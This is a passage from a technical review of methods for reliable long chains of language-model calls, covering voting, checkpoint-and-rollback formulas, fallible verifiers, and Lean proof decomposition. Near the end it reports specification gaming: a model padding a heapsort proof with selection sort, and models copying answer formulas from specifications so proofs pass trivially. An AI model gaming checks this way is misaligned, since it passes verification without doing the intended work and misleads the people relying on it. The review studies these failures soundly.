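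Their own analysis of shared errors undermines the guarantee. They report a correlation of 0.08 between models from different families, well below what the other studies found, and they derive an upper limit on the error rate for correlated voters:

error rate ≤ (1−ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × (error rate of one voter)

With a correlation of 0.08 and an error rate of 5% per voter, this limit is about 4,000 per million, more than a thousand times the claimed figure. The paper states that 11 voters could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 and still meet the standard, but solving its inequality for 13 voters gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

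The pattern of votes is another reason for doubt. If five voters each erred independently 5% of the time, about 2% of actions would have two or more wrong votes. Patel and colleagues report contested votes, such as three to two, on about 11% of actions. Either some actions were much harder than others, or the software failed to group correct answers that were worded differently. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

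MAKER's formulas also assume independence, but its main result does not depend on them, because the researchers checked a complete run against the known solution. That run shows that the method worked once, while the 95% chance of success they aimed for is still a prediction from the formulas.

Disagreement between voters can also be a warning. Kota accepted only the answers on which all three models agreed with high confidence. These answers covered 47% of the questions and were right 97.87% of the time. People could decide the rest. This is an improvement over 83%, but about one accepted answer in 47 was still wrong, which is too high an error rate for a chain of a million steps.

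### What the puzzle leaves out

The most obvious objection to MAKER is that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi almost instantly. The two rules in the prompt are nearly such a program already. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test how far a system made of model calls can go, using a task they could lengthen at will, rather than to solve the puzzle. That is a reasonable basis for an experiment, but not a reason to use MAKER where a program would do. Having such a program also made the experiment easier, because it supplied the correct answers needed to estimate *p*. The researchers acknowledge that other tasks may not allow such an efficient estimate.

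The prompt also supplied the strategy, so the run did not test whether a model can work out what to do. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately because they wanted to measure only execution (carrying out a plan), not insight (finding one). They add that the models usually proposed the same strategy when given none. Even so, choosing the right step was the hard part in Selection-Inference and least-to-most prompting, and here the supplied strategy already determined it.

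Another limitation is that the puzzle's state is small and exact. Twenty numbers on three pegs describe it completely, and two positions are either identical or different. Few office tasks are like this. A call that edits a contract may depend on something in an email from weeks earlier, and two good edits will rarely match word for word. The researchers suggest having a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judgment can also be wrong, and its errors may repeat. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into steps small enough for this method.

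They also answer the opposite complaint, that the test is too strict because most real work can tolerate a few mistakes. They argue that allowing no errors forces researchers to deal with rare failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, and that some safety-critical systems must be free of errors. Step 10,241 supports the first point, since a test that accepted 99% accuracy would never have drawn attention to it.

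### A test on multiplication

A preliminary experiment removed some of these limits by having the model decide how to split the task into steps. The task was to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, which language models often get wrong without a calculator.

One call proposes two simpler problems and a way to combine their answers. The system collects 2*k* − 1 proposals, and other calls vote on them until one has *k* votes. The system then splits each of the two problems in the same way, down to a fixed depth, and solves the smallest ones directly. Calls also vote on those solutions and on each combined answer. In this version, calls judge proposals written by other calls, whereas the Hanoi system only counted identical replies.

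With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, accuracy rose with *k*, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can also help with planning, but the task still has an exact answer and a well-known method, and it is far shorter than the Hanoi run.

Cognizant named planning and generating ideas as the next step for MAKER. Of the later applications, the Six Sigma Agent is the closest to everyday work, but its workflows had only six to eight actions. No one appears to have published a run comparable in length to MAKER's on a task where the model has to find the plan or where correct answers can differ in wording.

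## Checking and rolling back chains of calculations

MAKER collected several votes on every move, although the first reply was nearly always right. A system with a verifier can avoid most of those model calls. It makes one attempt, checks the result, and repeats the work since the last successful check only if the new check fails. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculated how much work this takes and tested their forecasts on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A harness is the software around a model that manages its context, memory and checks. The paper is mostly proofs and its experiments are small, but the researchers fixed their forecasts using one set of chains before testing them on another.

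### Sixteen linked mathematics problems

The first experiment used chains of 16 mathematics problems in which later problems depended on earlier answers. The design follows *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024), which linked pairs of school problems. In that paper, most models, especially small ones, solved fewer pairs than the product rule predicts, because the extra text distracted them and they reasoned poorly on the second problem.

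Zhao and colleagues built 100 chains from 207 problems, used 30 of them for development and kept the other 70 for the test:

| Method | Final answer right | All 16 answers right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-task call | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One call per problem, with the full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One call per problem, with only what it needs, plus a verifier | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

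Resending the history adds a lot of input because each call receives every earlier solution. The second call receives one, the third receives two, and the sixteenth receives fifteen, for a total of 120 copies. This total grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. Caching offsets some of the increase, since a provider can reuse its computation for text that several prompts share. On the development chains, calls with the full history used 11 times as much input as calls with only the necessary text, or about three times as much after allowing for caching.

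The whole-task call used the least input. However, these counts exclude the model's reasoning, which is output, so this was not an equal-budget comparison.

### What 70 chains can show

All three methods ran on the same 70 chains, so we can compare them by looking at the chains that one method solved and another did not. On final answers, the verified calls solved five chains that the whole-task call missed, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally reliable, a split this one-sided would occur one time in 16, which is the chance that five coin tosses all land the same way. If a chain counts as solved only when every answer in it is right, the split is six to none, which would occur one time in 32. Between the verified calls and the calls with the full history, the split on final answers is only three to none, which would occur one time in four.

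A perfect score on 70 chains is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. The real uncertainty is larger because the chains reuse problems. The 70 chains contain 16 problems each, or 1,120 in total, drawn from at most 207 different ones. Each problem appears more than five times on average, so a single hard one can cause several chains to fail.

The verified calls also had a shorter context than the calls with the full history, so either the verifier or the shorter context could have helped. Sinha and colleagues found that a model kept a running total correct for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, which exposed it to fewer of its own past errors. Prompting the model to check itself did not fully remove the harm from those errors.

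### Arithmetic chains with a known error rate

The second set of experiments used a task whose error rate the researchers could measure precisely. Each step multiplies a number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 16 digits. The next step starts from that result, and a chain has 16 steps. If a step kept two digits instead of 16, it might multiply 58 by 7 and add 3 to get 409, then keep 09.

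GPT-6 Astra got 4.9% of steps wrong on calibration chains. By the product rule, 16 unchecked steps should all succeed 0.951<sup>16</sup> = 44.8% of the time. On new chains, 51 of 100 runs succeeded, which is consistent with the forecast because chance alone would typically move such a count by about five. The error rate per step on the new chains was 4.89%, matching the predicted 4.9%.

The product rule works here because a wrong number carries through to the end. It can greatly underestimate the success of agents with more freedom. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent software requests, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them separately. At that rate, 20 independent segments would all succeed about 35% of the time, but GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of the 20-segment chains. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which did not require every intermediate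 check to pass again, and part probably reflects real competence.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models recovery by distinguishing clean runs, runs that contain an error and runs that have failed permanently. In this model, success over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers. In 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites, agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. The arithmetic chains have no such recovery, so a separate check has to provide it.

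### How often to check

Suppose a check takes *c* model calls and never makes a mistake. If the system checks every *k* steps, each attempt at a segment takes *k* + *c* calls. If each step has error rate *e*, the probability that all *k* steps are right and the segment passes is (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If the segment fails, the system goes back to the last number that passed and repeats the segment.

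An event with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so a segment takes (1 − *e*)<sup>−*k*</sup> attempts. A chain of *n* steps has *n*/*k* segments, which gives an expected cost of

*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − *e*)<sup>−*k*</sup>

For 16 steps, an error rate of 4.89% and a check that costs as much as one step, the formula gives:

| Steps between checks | Segments | Cost of one attempt | Average attempts per segment | Total cost |
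|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 1.05 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.22 | 24.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 1.49 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 1 | 17 | 2.23 | 37.9 |

Checking every step of a 16-step chain takes 16 checks, even though each step nearly always succeeds. Checking only at the end takes one check, but more than half of the attempts fail, and the system has to repeat all 16 steps after each failure. With a check every four steps, the steps and checks total 20 operations, and repeated work adds only 4.4 more on average. An unchecked run takes 16 operations but fails more than half the time.

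Setting the derivative of log *T*(*k*) to zero gives the best interval directly:

*k*\* = ½(√(*c*² + 4*c*/β) − *c*), where β = −ln(1 − *e*)

For these values, *k*\* is 3.99. When errors are rare and checks take little work, the formula is close to √(*c*/*e*), so a check that takes four times as much work should be run about half as often. More reliable models also need fewer checks. If each step failed about 0.56% of the time, the rate implied by the whole-task call's 64 fully correct chains, the best interval would be 13 steps.

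To test the formula, Zhao and colleagues used a program that checked segments perfectly. They forecast 1.051, 1.222 and 2.230 attempts per segment for intervals of 1, 4 and 16 steps, and measured 1.049, 1.208 and 2.083. When a check counted as one step of work, the four-step interval took 24.2 steps of work, against a forecast of 24.4. When a check counted as 4 or 16 steps, the intervals that took the least work were 8 and 16 steps respectively, as forecast. In the 16-step case, however, the formula's forecasts of total work for those two intervals are within half a percent of each other, so that match is weak evidence.

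Computer engineers have long handled the same problem by saving a large computer's state at intervals, so that a crash does not destroy all the work. In 1974, J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval, which is about √(2*C*μ) if saving takes time *C* and failures occur every μ on average. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies errors that corrupt data without stopping the program, which are more like a model's wrong number. A crash wastes half a segment on average because it stops the program at once, but a silent error wastes the whole segment because the program runs until the next check. This is why Zhao and colleagues' approximation lacks the factor of 2.

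Aupy and colleagues also considered saving the state several times between checks, so that the computer doesn't always have to return to the start of the segment after a failure. This would suit chains whose state is a single number, since saving it takes almost no time or storage.

### When the price of a check depends on the segment

The formula assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however many steps it covers. This is reasonable for a program that looks only at the start and end of a segment. If the verifier has to read every step, the work grows with the length of the segment, and checking less often no longer saves any. Zhao and colleagues show that checking every step is best when the work is purely proportional to the number of steps. If each check also takes a fixed amount of work, longer intervals can still be better.

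People who supervise agents face a version of this tradeoff. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When something went wrong, the participants usually read the history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. One participant said checking every step would be worse than doing the task without an agent. The researchers then calculated when the agent should ask for confirmation and tested this schedule with 48 people. Tasks took 13.54% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks.

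### The held-out policy test

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether they could use their calculations to choose a method in advance. The candidates were no checking, voting, checking each step, rolling back segments, and combining step checks with rollback. They fixed a rule beforehand for choosing a method that used little computation and would fail on at most 10% of chains. They counted each check as 0.874 model calls, based on the tokens GPT-6 Astra used to judge an answer "yes" or "no".

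The rule selected rollback every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once and had an average cost of 25.2 per chain, as forecast, with a 95% interval of 24.1 to 26.4. It had the lowest cost of the policies that met the target. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, well below the 10% limit.

The simple formula gives a cost of 23.8 at this price, so the forecast probably allowed for more repeated work. The formula also predicts no failures, because a perfect check never accepts a wrong result, so the one failure may have come from a limit on retries.

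The biggest limitation is that the researchers supplied the program that did the checking. It combined the constants of all the steps in a segment into a single calculation. For example, multiplying by 3 and adding 1, then multiplying by 7 and adding 2, is the same as multiplying by 21 and adding 9. The program could therefore compute the correct result for a segment and compare it with the model's number.

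As with the Towers of Hanoi, such a program could solve the whole task without the model. The researchers did not count the computation this arithmetic takes, and they say the result depends on having such a check. The test is good evidence that the formula can choose an interval when a perfect check exists. Proof checkers are close to perfect checks in formal mathematics, but most other work has to be checked by a model or an incomplete set of tests.

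### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Suppose a model gets 5% of steps wrong, and the verifier passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 9,500 are right and 9,025 of those pass. Of the 500 wrong attempts, 100 pass. So 100 of the 9,125 accepted answers, or 1.1%, are wrong.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. If the verifier passes wrong answers with probability *p<sub>a</sub>* and rejects right ones with probability *p<sub>r</sub>*, and an answer must pass *t* independent checks, then

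odds that an accepted answer is wrong = (*e*/(1 − *e*)) × (*p<sub>a</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>r</sub>*))<sup>*t*</sup>

In the example, the odds start at 5 to 95, and each check multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The table applies this to a chain of 16 steps, with a check priced at one model call and the system retrying each step until an answer passes:

| Checks per answer | Accepted steps that are wrong | Chance that all 16 are right | Expected cost |
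|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 44.0% | 16.0 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 83.8% | 35.1 |
| 2 | 0.23% | 96.3% | 55.9 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 99.2% | 78.5 |

A perfect check every four steps would take about 24.6 units of work here and leave no errors. The imperfect verifier takes more work even with one check per step, and about one chain in six still fails. Extra checks help only if the verifier passes wrong answers less often than right ones. They also reject more right answers, so adding checks increases the number of attempts.

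Retrying cannot remove the errors a verifier accepts. In the example with one check, 1.1% of accepted steps are wrong however many attempts the system makes, because it stops at the first answer that passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that these false acceptances limit accuracy at any compute budget. They also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers were penalized.

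The same verifier is also less useful on harder steps. If the model gets half of its steps wrong instead of 5%, one check still leaves 17% of accepted answers wrong.

A verifier can lower a system's success rate if the system cannot retry. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analyzed a software agent that solved 32.5% of its tasks with one attempt each. Filtering those attempts through a model that judged the code lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct solutions and the agent could not try again.

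### Measured error rates and repeated checks

Real verifiers are often worse than the one in the example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in training. On a standard set of mathematics problems, one model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With those rates and a 5% step error, one check per step would give a 72% chance of completing 16 steps correctly. A rule-based program on the same problems accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones. In a chain with retries, rejecting a right answer is usually less harmful than accepting a wrong one, because it mostly just adds attempts.

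The odds formula also applies only if a second check gives new information. If the verifier always accepts the same 20% of wrong answers and rejects the other 80%, a second check would catch no more errors but would still reject some right answers. The error rate among accepted steps would rise from 1.10% to 1.15%, despite the extra computation.

Iyengar tested eight models as judges of mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-70B. A single randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones. Taking the majority of nine judgments raised these rates to 53.4% and 95.5%, so the extra judgments did not separate right from wrong any better. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. But on a set of hard science questions, the same procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so whether repeated checks help has to be measured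 for each task.

Zhao and colleagues also found that acceptance rates differed between the model's own wrong answers and answers they had corrupted artificially, so testing a verifier on planted errors can give a misleading estimate of how often it will accept real ones. The rates can also vary by model. In Iyengar's data, 1.5% of the wrong programs from the small model Vicuna-7B passed a fixed set of programming tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o.

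Having a model check its own work is convenient but tends to help least. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already do so while solving. Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was in general.

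GPT-6 Astra checked its own answers in the 70 mathematics chains, and every chain was correct. Self-checking makes the perfect score more surprising, but the score doesn't show how many errors the verifier caught. The short contexts or chance may explain part of the score.

### Combining rough and reliable checks

A cheap, fallible check can still reduce the need for an expensive, reliable one. In an example that Zhao and colleagues worked out, a chain has 1,020 steps with a 5% error rate. The cheap check costs 0.2 model calls, passes 1% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The perfect segment check costs two calls:

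| Policy | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Perfect check about every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check on every step and a perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The imperfect check removes most errors immediately, so the perfect check rarely finds one and can run a tenth as often. The combined policy also leaves no errors, whereas the two imperfect checks alone only keep the chance of a failed chain below 5%. These figures again assume that errors are independent and that a perfect check is available.

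### Uneven error rates

When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra repeat the same steps in the arithmetic chains, its error rate varied sharply with the number and constants involved. A model of the errors that included this variation predicted failures on new chains much better than a single average rate did. Voting without a verifier still solved all six chains they tried, using 15 votes per step, or 240 calls per chain.

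The checkpoint formula can tolerate some variation in error rates. If every step's error rate stays between 2% and 10%, including on retries after a rollback, a 16-step chain checked every four steps takes the equivalent of 21.7 to 30.5 steps on average, counting checks and retries. This range holds even if the errors are not independent.

Errors concentrated in a few very hard steps require more computation than the same errors spread evenly. If the average error of 4.89% came entirely from one step that fails 78% of the time, three of the four segments would pass on the first attempt, but the fourth would need almost five attempts on average. Total computation would rise from 24.4 to 38.0. If the model always got that step wrong, a perfect verifier would reject every attempt and the system would never get past it.

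## Formal proofs and verified code built from subgoals

The rollback experiments relied on a program that already had the right answer, but a proof checker can verify a proof without a correct one to compare it with. Mathematicians use these checkers for theorems, and programmers use them to prove that a program meets its specification.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and their proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones or from accepted axioms. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

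A lemma is a smaller theorem that helps prove a larger one. *Seed-Prover* (2025) illustrates this with a proof that 1 + 2 = 3. The proof uses two lemmas, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, from which the theorem follows. In an ordinary chain of calls, a wrong answer to the first step would pass to the next, but Lean would reject any attempt to prove that 1 + 1 = 3, so the finished proof could not depend on that false lemma.

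Checking each lemma separately greatly reduces the number of attempts a long proof needs. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and a model proves each one half of the time. Writing all ten at once succeeds about one time in 1,000. If the software checks each lemma separately and keeps those that pass, each lemma takes two attempts on average, or 20 for the whole proof. Extra attempts use more computation, as with any verifier, but the software still rejects every wrong proof.

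Splitting can make a proof easier to find, but it doesn't make the finished proof more trustworthy, since Lean checks an unsplit proof just as strictly. The calculation also exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because a model that receives Lean's error messages can repair part of a long proof without starting again.

### From sketch to finished proof

Systems that split proofs mostly follow the same loop. A model sketches the proof and states the lemmas it needs. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands for a missing proof, so it can check that the lemmas together imply the theorem before they are proved. Separate model calls then try to prove the lemmas, using Lean's error messages to correct failed attempts. Once every lemma has a proof, the software combines the proofs and Lean checks the result. If a lemma is false or too hard to prove, the model revises the sketch or splits the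 lemma further.

*MechMath* (2026) describes a system that splits only what it cannot prove directly. The model first writes the whole proof in Lean and tries to fix the errors. A long proof can produce hundreds of error messages, too many to handle at once. After a set number of rounds of fixes, the software turns each remaining gap into a separate subgoal and repeats the process on it.

Lemmas also let a system use partial progress. *Seed-Prover*'s system records which lemmas it has proved and can combine lemmas from different attempts at the same theorem.

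### Proving that a loop is correct

A program adds up the first *n* odd numbers, and its specification requires the result to be *n*². The program sets *total* and *i* to 0. While *i* is less than *n*, it adds 2*i* + 1 to *total* and then adds 1 to *i*.

Testing can cover only some values of *n*. A proof for every *n* needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. Suppose the model proposes *total* = *i*². This holds at the start, since 0 = 0², and each pass preserves it, since *i*² + 2*i* + 1 = (*i* + 1)².

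The last subgoal then fails. The loop stops once *i* is no longer less than *n*, but the invariant does not rule out that *i* has gone past *n*, so *total* = *n*² does not follow. The failed subgoal shows what is missing, and the model adds *i* ≤ *n* to the invariant. The complete proof has four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the model or solver has to prove |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 = 0² and 0 ≤ *n* |
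| Each pass | If *total* = *i*² and *i* < *n*, then *total* + 2*i* + 1 = (*i* + 1)² and *i* + 1 ≤ *n* |
| End | If *total* = *i*², *i* ≤ *n* and *i* is not less than *n*, then *total* = *n*² |
| Termination | *n* − *i* gets smaller with every pass |

The earlier proof that each pass preserves *total* = *i*² is still valid, so the system can reuse it.

### One agent against many in WybeCoder

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that starts with only a specification. A model writes the program and its invariants, and ordinary software derives the subgoals. The automatic solver CVC5 proves the routine ones. Separate agents work on each remaining subgoal in Lean, in parallel.

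An agent that considers its subgoal unprovable can request a change to the program or its invariants. The software names each subgoal after the invariant it comes from, so it can match old proofs to the new subgoals after a change.

In one example, GPT-5 wrote a program that adds up the fourth powers of the first *n* odd numbers. The solver CVC5 proved most of the subgoals, but the one at the end of the loop needed an 82-line proof that two forms of the same polynomial are equal.

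The researchers compared this system with a sequential agent, a single agent that writes the program and its proof together, receives Lean's errors and tries again with its earlier attempts in context. They used two collections of programming tasks, Verina with 189 and Clever with 161, and required programs that work step by step with changing variables. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

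| Model | Verina, sequential | Verina, subgoals | Clever, sequential | Clever, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

Splitting helped only Gemini, and the other three models did worse with it even though the subgoal system had twice the turn limit. The sequential method allowed 16 independent attempts of up to 32 turns each, or 512 turns per task, while the subgoal system could use 128 agents with up to 8 turns each, or 1,024 turns. Gemini's gain on Verina was four tasks. Gloeckle and colleagues also plotted both methods' solve rates on Verina against computation. At equal computation, Gemini did better with subgoals, by what they call a significant margin, and the other three models did better without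 them.

Their explanation is that the better method depends on the model and the budget. Sequential agents are very efficient when the budget is small, while the subgoal system can benefit from more computation in a single attempt. With GPT-5 on Clever, extending one run of the subgoal system was better than starting a second for budgets up to about 1,200 model calls. For the sequential agent, the limit was about 22 calls. They do not identify what made Gemini different.

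Task size may be part of the reason. Most of the programs are short, so a single agent can keep the code, the invariants and the proof in one context and change them together. An agent assigned to one subgoal has to request such a change and wait for another agent to make it. The lower turn limit may also have hurt the subgoal system, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of splitting.

How the agents share work also matters. In an earlier design, several agents edited one shared file, adding lemmas or changing the program. This design did worse than both of the other methods, and the researchers abandoned it.

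### Splitting a sorting program by hand

The researchers tested the system on harder programs using sorting algorithms. Models often succeeded with simple methods such as insertion sort, but failed with Heapsort, Quicksort and Mergesort. When the researchers divided each of these three into three routines and wrote a specification for each routine, the system completed Heapsort. It also completed two of the three routines for both Quicksort and Mergesort, but the hardest routine in each remained unproved.

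Heapsort took 357 agents running Claude Opus 4.5, the same model that did better without subgoals on the benchmark tasks. The finished file has about 2,000 lines. The researchers describe this as a sign of both scalability and "a certain degree of inefficiency". The result suggests that dividing a program into routines can help when the whole is too hard, but people chose how to divide it.

### Provers with and without lemmas

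Another prover shows a much larger gain from splitting. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to split proofs about existing programs into lemmas and then prove them. They also replaced parts of the system with other models to see what each contributed. The table shows the share of Verina tasks solved:

| Model that splits | Model that proves | Tasks solved |
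|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |
| None | GPT-OSS-120B | 20.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% |

The first comparison is confounded because a second, stronger model does the splitting. The last two rows use one open model throughout, and its success rate still more than doubled.

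However, the unsplit runs in *Goedel-Code-Prover* wrote whole proofs, while the split system could revise each lemma up to 128 times using Lean's error messages. The gain therefore reflects feedback and extra computation as well as splitting. In WybeCoder, where the sequential agent also received error messages, splitting usually lowered the solve rate. The two studies set different tasks, but feedback probably accounts for much of the gain in *Goedel-Code-Prover*.

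### False and useless lemmas

A model can propose lemmas that imply the theorem but are impossible to prove. In an example from *Goedel-Code-Prover*, a lemma states that a list is empty and has a length greater than zero. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would confirm that this lemma implies the theorem. The system would then use up its budget trying to prove it.

To prevent this, the software tries each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole split if it finds a counterexample. It also has to avoid lemmas that are as hard as the original theorem. As a rough measure of difficulty, it counts the logical and program operators in a statement and gives each split this score:

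*S* = *v* × max(1 − *d̄* / *d*(*G*), 0)

Here *d*(*G*) is the number of operators in the original goal, and *d̄* is a smoothed maximum of the lemmas' operator counts, which is never lower than the largest count. The factor *v* is 1 if the lemmas imply the goal and survive the random tests, and 0 otherwise. A lemma that repeats the goal therefore scores zero.

One task concerns a program that finds the only number in a list that does not appear twice. The system splits the goal, which has 18 operators, into a 7-operator lemma about the unique number and an 8-operator lemma about all the others. The score is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56.

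Given one Verina task that the system solved and one that it did not, the raw score ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. Choosing the lemmas still took most of the work, as it had in Selection-Inference. Across three collections of tasks, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed splits because the model had not shown that the lemmas implied the goal. In 32% to 46% of runs, random tests found at least one false lemma. These tests can miss a lemma that is false only for rare inputs.

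### Tens of thousands of theorems

The largest Lean proof so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for any whole number *n* above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents translated a known proof into Lean in 11 days. The agents proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. They wrote 13 million lines and produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem.

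The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform built around a graph of theorem statements and the links between them. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next, and a plain-language description of each theorem helped them find results they could reuse.

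A proved theorem is unusually easy for one agent to hand to another, because later proofs need only its statement. The early failures show that the agents also required a shared record of what they had proved and what they still needed. Anthropic did not run a controlled comparison, so it is uncertain how much the graph helped, but no model could have held a proof this long in one context.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied proofs to ordinary software on a similar scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs.

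*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions in 239 test programs for every input smaller than 64 MB. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports a total of 180 million lines of proof, which averages about 750,000 per test program.

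Each test program has its own theorem, which gave the project a natural first split. The project's totals show how much Claude proved, but not how it divided individual proofs or whether a single agent would have done better.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem expresses what people wanted. In WybeCoder's first completed version of Heapsort, the main routine contained a second, slower sorting algorithm, selection sort. Its output was correctly sorted and Lean accepted the proof, but a person reading the code found the problem.

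The cause was a gap in a handwritten specification. Heapsort repeatedly moves the largest remaining element to the end of the list and calls another routine to rearrange the rest. The specification of that routine did not require it to leave the elements at the end unchanged. The main routine could rely only on this specification, so the model added selection sort to make sure the result was sorted. After the researchers added the missing condition, the system produced and proved a proper heapsort.

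Specifications can also make a task too easy. Some Verina specifications contain a formula that computes the answer, so a model can copy it into the program and prove almost nothing, and Lean will still accept the proof. When Gloeckle and colleagues allowed such solutions, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the tasks with subgoals. The rate fell to 51.9% after they added a model to reject these programs.

The benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of Clever's 161 entries. When Gloeckle and colleagues translated Clever, they corrected the impossible specifications they identified. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice, because programs can satisfy it.

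The theorem may also describe something other than the software people run. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case where Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote part of a software kit in Lean and found real bugs. They point out that a proof about the Lean version establishes nothing about the original code unless the two match. The 123-library project reduced this risk by working with compiled code, but its proofs still depend on a model of the processor and the operating system.

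The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easier to check. A separate program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

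## Scene editing with the exact steps moved into ordinary code

In formal proofs, the model writes each step and a program checks it. When a program can compute the answer to a step, it can do that step itself, and the model does the rest of the task. This prevents the model from getting that step wrong, but flaws in the program can still cause errors.

### Program-aided prompting

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to arithmetic. The model, code-davinci-002, read a word problem and wrote a short Python program, which ordinary software then ran. To find how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes the multiplication and subtraction as code, and the software calculates the answer. This method solved 72.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 65.6% for chain of thought. When the researchers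 replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, the method solved 61.2% and chain of thought solved 23.1%.

Current models do school arithmetic reliably without help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) retested the method on problems with changed names and numbers and found it the least robust of the methods compared. A model that misreads a problem writes the wrong program, and as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the software runs that program exactly as written. Some current products still use the idea. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a feature in which Claude writes Python code that calls several tools, and only the final output enters its context.

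Gao and colleagues had the model write the code, so their method helped only models that could program. An early GPT-3 model that was weak at coding did worse with it than with chain of thought.

### One request in the scene editor

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) avoids this requirement by having a person write the program in advance. The task is to edit a 3D scene in response to plain-language requests. Each edit is a command of the form `$S(selector).op(args)`, where `selector` selects objects by label, `op` is the operation, and `args` contains its settings.

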